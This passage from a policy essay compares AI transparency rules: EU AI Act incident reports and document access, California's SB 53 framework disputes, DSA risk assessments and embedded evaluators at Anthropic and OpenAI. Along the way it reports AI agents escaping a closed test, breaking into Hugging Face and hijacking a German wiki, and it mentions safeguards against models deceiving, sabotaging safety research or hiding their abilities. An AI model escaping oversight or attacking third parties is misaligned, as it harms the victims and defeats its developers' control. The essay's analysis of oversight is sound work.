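Even the wiki entry is open to dispute. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received a report. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's statement is the better evidence, and Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI reported nothing until the researchers had gone public. Outsiders can't check, because the report is confidential and Regnier refused to say when OpenAI had sent it. The Next Web's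 *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date matters most, since the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

In all three cases, the public first heard from someone other than OpenAI or the AI Office. This is good evidence that a regulator that waits for companies' reports will miss things. It is weaker evidence for publishing documentation, because the people who raised the alarm noticed agents on real websites and servers and didn't need a Model Report to do so.

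It is also uncertain whether OpenAI had to report any of this. The AI Act does not apply to the research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters interprets the Act as probably not requiring OpenAI to report the attack. Herbosch and Bastians think OpenAI did have to report it, but that the duty may not cover later incidents. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) describes why that rule is hard to apply to a model that escaped from a closed test.

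It is also unclear whether California's SB 53 covers the break-in. According to LawAI, three of the law's four types of critical safety incident don't apply. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, but it has several conditions, and LawAI doubts that the attack meets all of them. The best-known AI safety incident of the year may therefore fall outside both laws. The public and the AI Office may have heard of it mainly because Hugging Face, the victim, had already published an account and OpenAI chose to be open. By then, Hugging Face had also reported the attack to the police, so it would have been awkward for OpenAI to stay silent.

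### Asking for the AI Office's files

Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens and residents can ask to see documents that EU institutions hold, including the AI Office's files, without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the European Ombudsman or to court.

The law applies only to documents the AI Office has, which would include Alder-1's Model Report but perhaps not its Form. If a journalist requested the report, the Commission would normally consult the provider, which would object. The Commission would have to withhold anything whose disclosure would harm the provider's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favoured disclosure. It would also have to consider releasing the rest.

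Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice suggest how a dispute might go. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the Court let the Commission presume that the whole file of a cartel investigation was confidential without examining each document. In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020), a drug company failed to stop the EU's medicines regulator from releasing a clinical study report, because the regulator didn't have to presume confidentiality and the company had not shown concretely how release would hurt it. xAI had a similar problem in California because its claims about trade secrets were too general.

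A Model Report looks more like the clinical study. The company writes it before selling the product, and the regulator relies on it to protect the public. Answers to the AI Office's information requests look more like the cartel file, at least while an investigation is open. However, the medicines regulator wanted to release the study, so a journalist facing an unwilling AI Office would be in a weaker position. The AI Act's duty to protect confidential information also gives the Office another reason to refuse. The Office has had formal powers for only four months, so the courts have probably not yet ruled on its files.

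Even a successful request would often come too late. An appeal to the EU courts can take more than a year, and Alder-1 may have a successor by then. The access law may be more useful for learning afterwards how the AI Office handled a case than for checking a model still in wide use.

### Outsiders who checked a company's promises

SB 53 makes a developer's published framework binding, so outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did. The first prominent attempt came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an allegation about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026).

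OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with a high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as such a model. The Midas Project used only public documents to argue that the company didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to the safety report released with the model, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI didn't think the model had the second.

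An explanation published with the model is better than one written after a complaint. Still, it is a weakness in the Californian approach if a company can decide what its promise means in the document that is supposed to show it kept the promise. Ambiguity also helps the company legally, because SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. But the dispute put the disagreement on record, and OpenAI can't easily use the same ambiguity again without readers noticing.

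In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). It alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but hadn't done so for its latest models. This type of claim is easier to judge because anyone can check whether the promised document is on the website. If it is missing, the case for a breach depends on whether the framework promised that document for those models.

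Neither allegation seems to have led to a penalty so far. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, decides whether to sue, and a small watchdog can't force him to. He did sue OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 might still come into the case, because a claim of unfair competition can rest on a breach of another law.

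Part of the suit does depend on what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. No court has tested these allegations. But if they are right, public statements have a use that confidential ones lack, since a company can't mislead consumers with a document they never see. A false statement in a confidential file could still lead to a fine in the EU, though only the AI Office could find it.

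Officials in other American states had even less information. A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, and their letter cites press reports in its account of the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Most governments likewise have no AI Office and no right to a Model Report, so a company's publications are the best documentation they are likely to get.

People have also read the EU's one compulsory publication, the summary of training data. Euractiv reported that many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none at all. When the Commission sent out its copyright questions in August, some went to developers that hadn't published the summary. The Commission may have noticed the missing summaries itself, but outsiders could notice them too, which they couldn't have done with a missing Form.

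These examples involve very few people. One watchdog, the Midas Project, made both SB 53 allegations, and a few specialist reporters did much of the other work. That fits the argument that publication needs only one competent reader to be useful, but it also means that the system could stop working if the Midas Project ran out of money.

### Four years of platform reports in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires some companies to publish risk assessments. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services and have an independent auditor check their compliance. They send the full results to the authorities and publish a version with confidential information removed.

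The first platforms had to complete their assessments in the summer of 2023, but the public couldn't read them until late November 2024. The DSA allows this delay because a platform can wait for its auditor and then take another three months to publish. A similar delay would be worse for AI models, which developers often replace within a year. SB 53 avoids it by requiring the transparency report at release.

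In March 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of digital rights organisations, published an analysis of the first reports. It found that platforms focused on harmful user posts and said less about risks from their own design, such as recommendation systems. The reports also gave little data to show that the companies' countermeasures worked, and little sign that the platforms had consulted the people affected. Much of this supports the prediction that published assessments become boilerplate, which can describe a platform's policies at length without giving readers any figures to check.

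Many of the group's members campaign for stricter rules on platforms. A researcher could easily make a more neutral measure of boilerplate by counting the share of sentences that are nearly identical in two consecutive reports from the same platform, and in reports from competing platforms. High overlap wouldn't prove that the assessments were poor, because some risks don't change from year to year. Unchanged text in a section about a new feature would be harder to justify.

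Platforms must also maintain a public, searchable database of advertisements and give researchers access to certain data. These duties are easier to enforce than the duty to write a good risk assessment because they leave less to judgement. An outsider can try the database and see whether it works. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for faults in its advertisement database, for obstructing researchers' access to data, and for the misleading design of its blue checkmarks. This one case is not enough to conclude that the Commission can't enforce the risk assessment duty.

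For AI models, the closest equivalent would be a few standard figures in every published report, such as those on outside testing mentioned earlier. Experience with the DSA offers less support for requiring another long narrative document.

### Assessors who work inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let independent assessors see much more than the public does and publish what they found. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in September, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gave the details. Six METR staff have access similar to an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

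OpenAI set out its terms a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreed scope may matter more than the redactions, because readers can see where text has been redacted but can't tell which questions an assessor wasn't allowed to investigate unless the scope is also public.

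METR used this access in its November 2026 review of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August, and concluded that the company had understated how much its research was accelerating. An outsider with only the risk report could hardly have shown this, because the evidence was inside the company and much of it concerned unreleased models. This weakens the claim that publication lets competent readers find mistakes. They can find a weak method or a missing document, but they usually can't detect a misleading description of facts they can't see.

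But METR could publicly say that Anthropic's claim was too low because Anthropic had published it, and readers who had relied on the August report learned that they should adjust their view. If the report had gone only to a regulator, METR might have sent its correction there too. The regulator would then have been better informed, but researchers, customers and legislators would not have known about the claim or the error.

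Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is imperfect, because American bank examiners report to the government and keep their findings confidential, whereas METR publishes its own. Banks must also publish audited accounts whether or not they have resident examiners, so even the most intrusive form of bank supervision adds to public disclosure rather than replacing it.

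The AI companies' arrangements are also voluntary. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access, only days before Amodei announced his commitment to embedded evaluators. A company that can choose its assessors and agree their scope can also end the arrangement, perhaps when their findings are most inconvenient. Other developers do not have to give anyone access.

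Hungary has proposed a compulsory version, with EU safety teams inside the leading developers. This would give the AI Office the depth of access it now lacks. But under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, the public would probably learn less from those teams than it does from METR, unless the law also gave the teams a right to publish.
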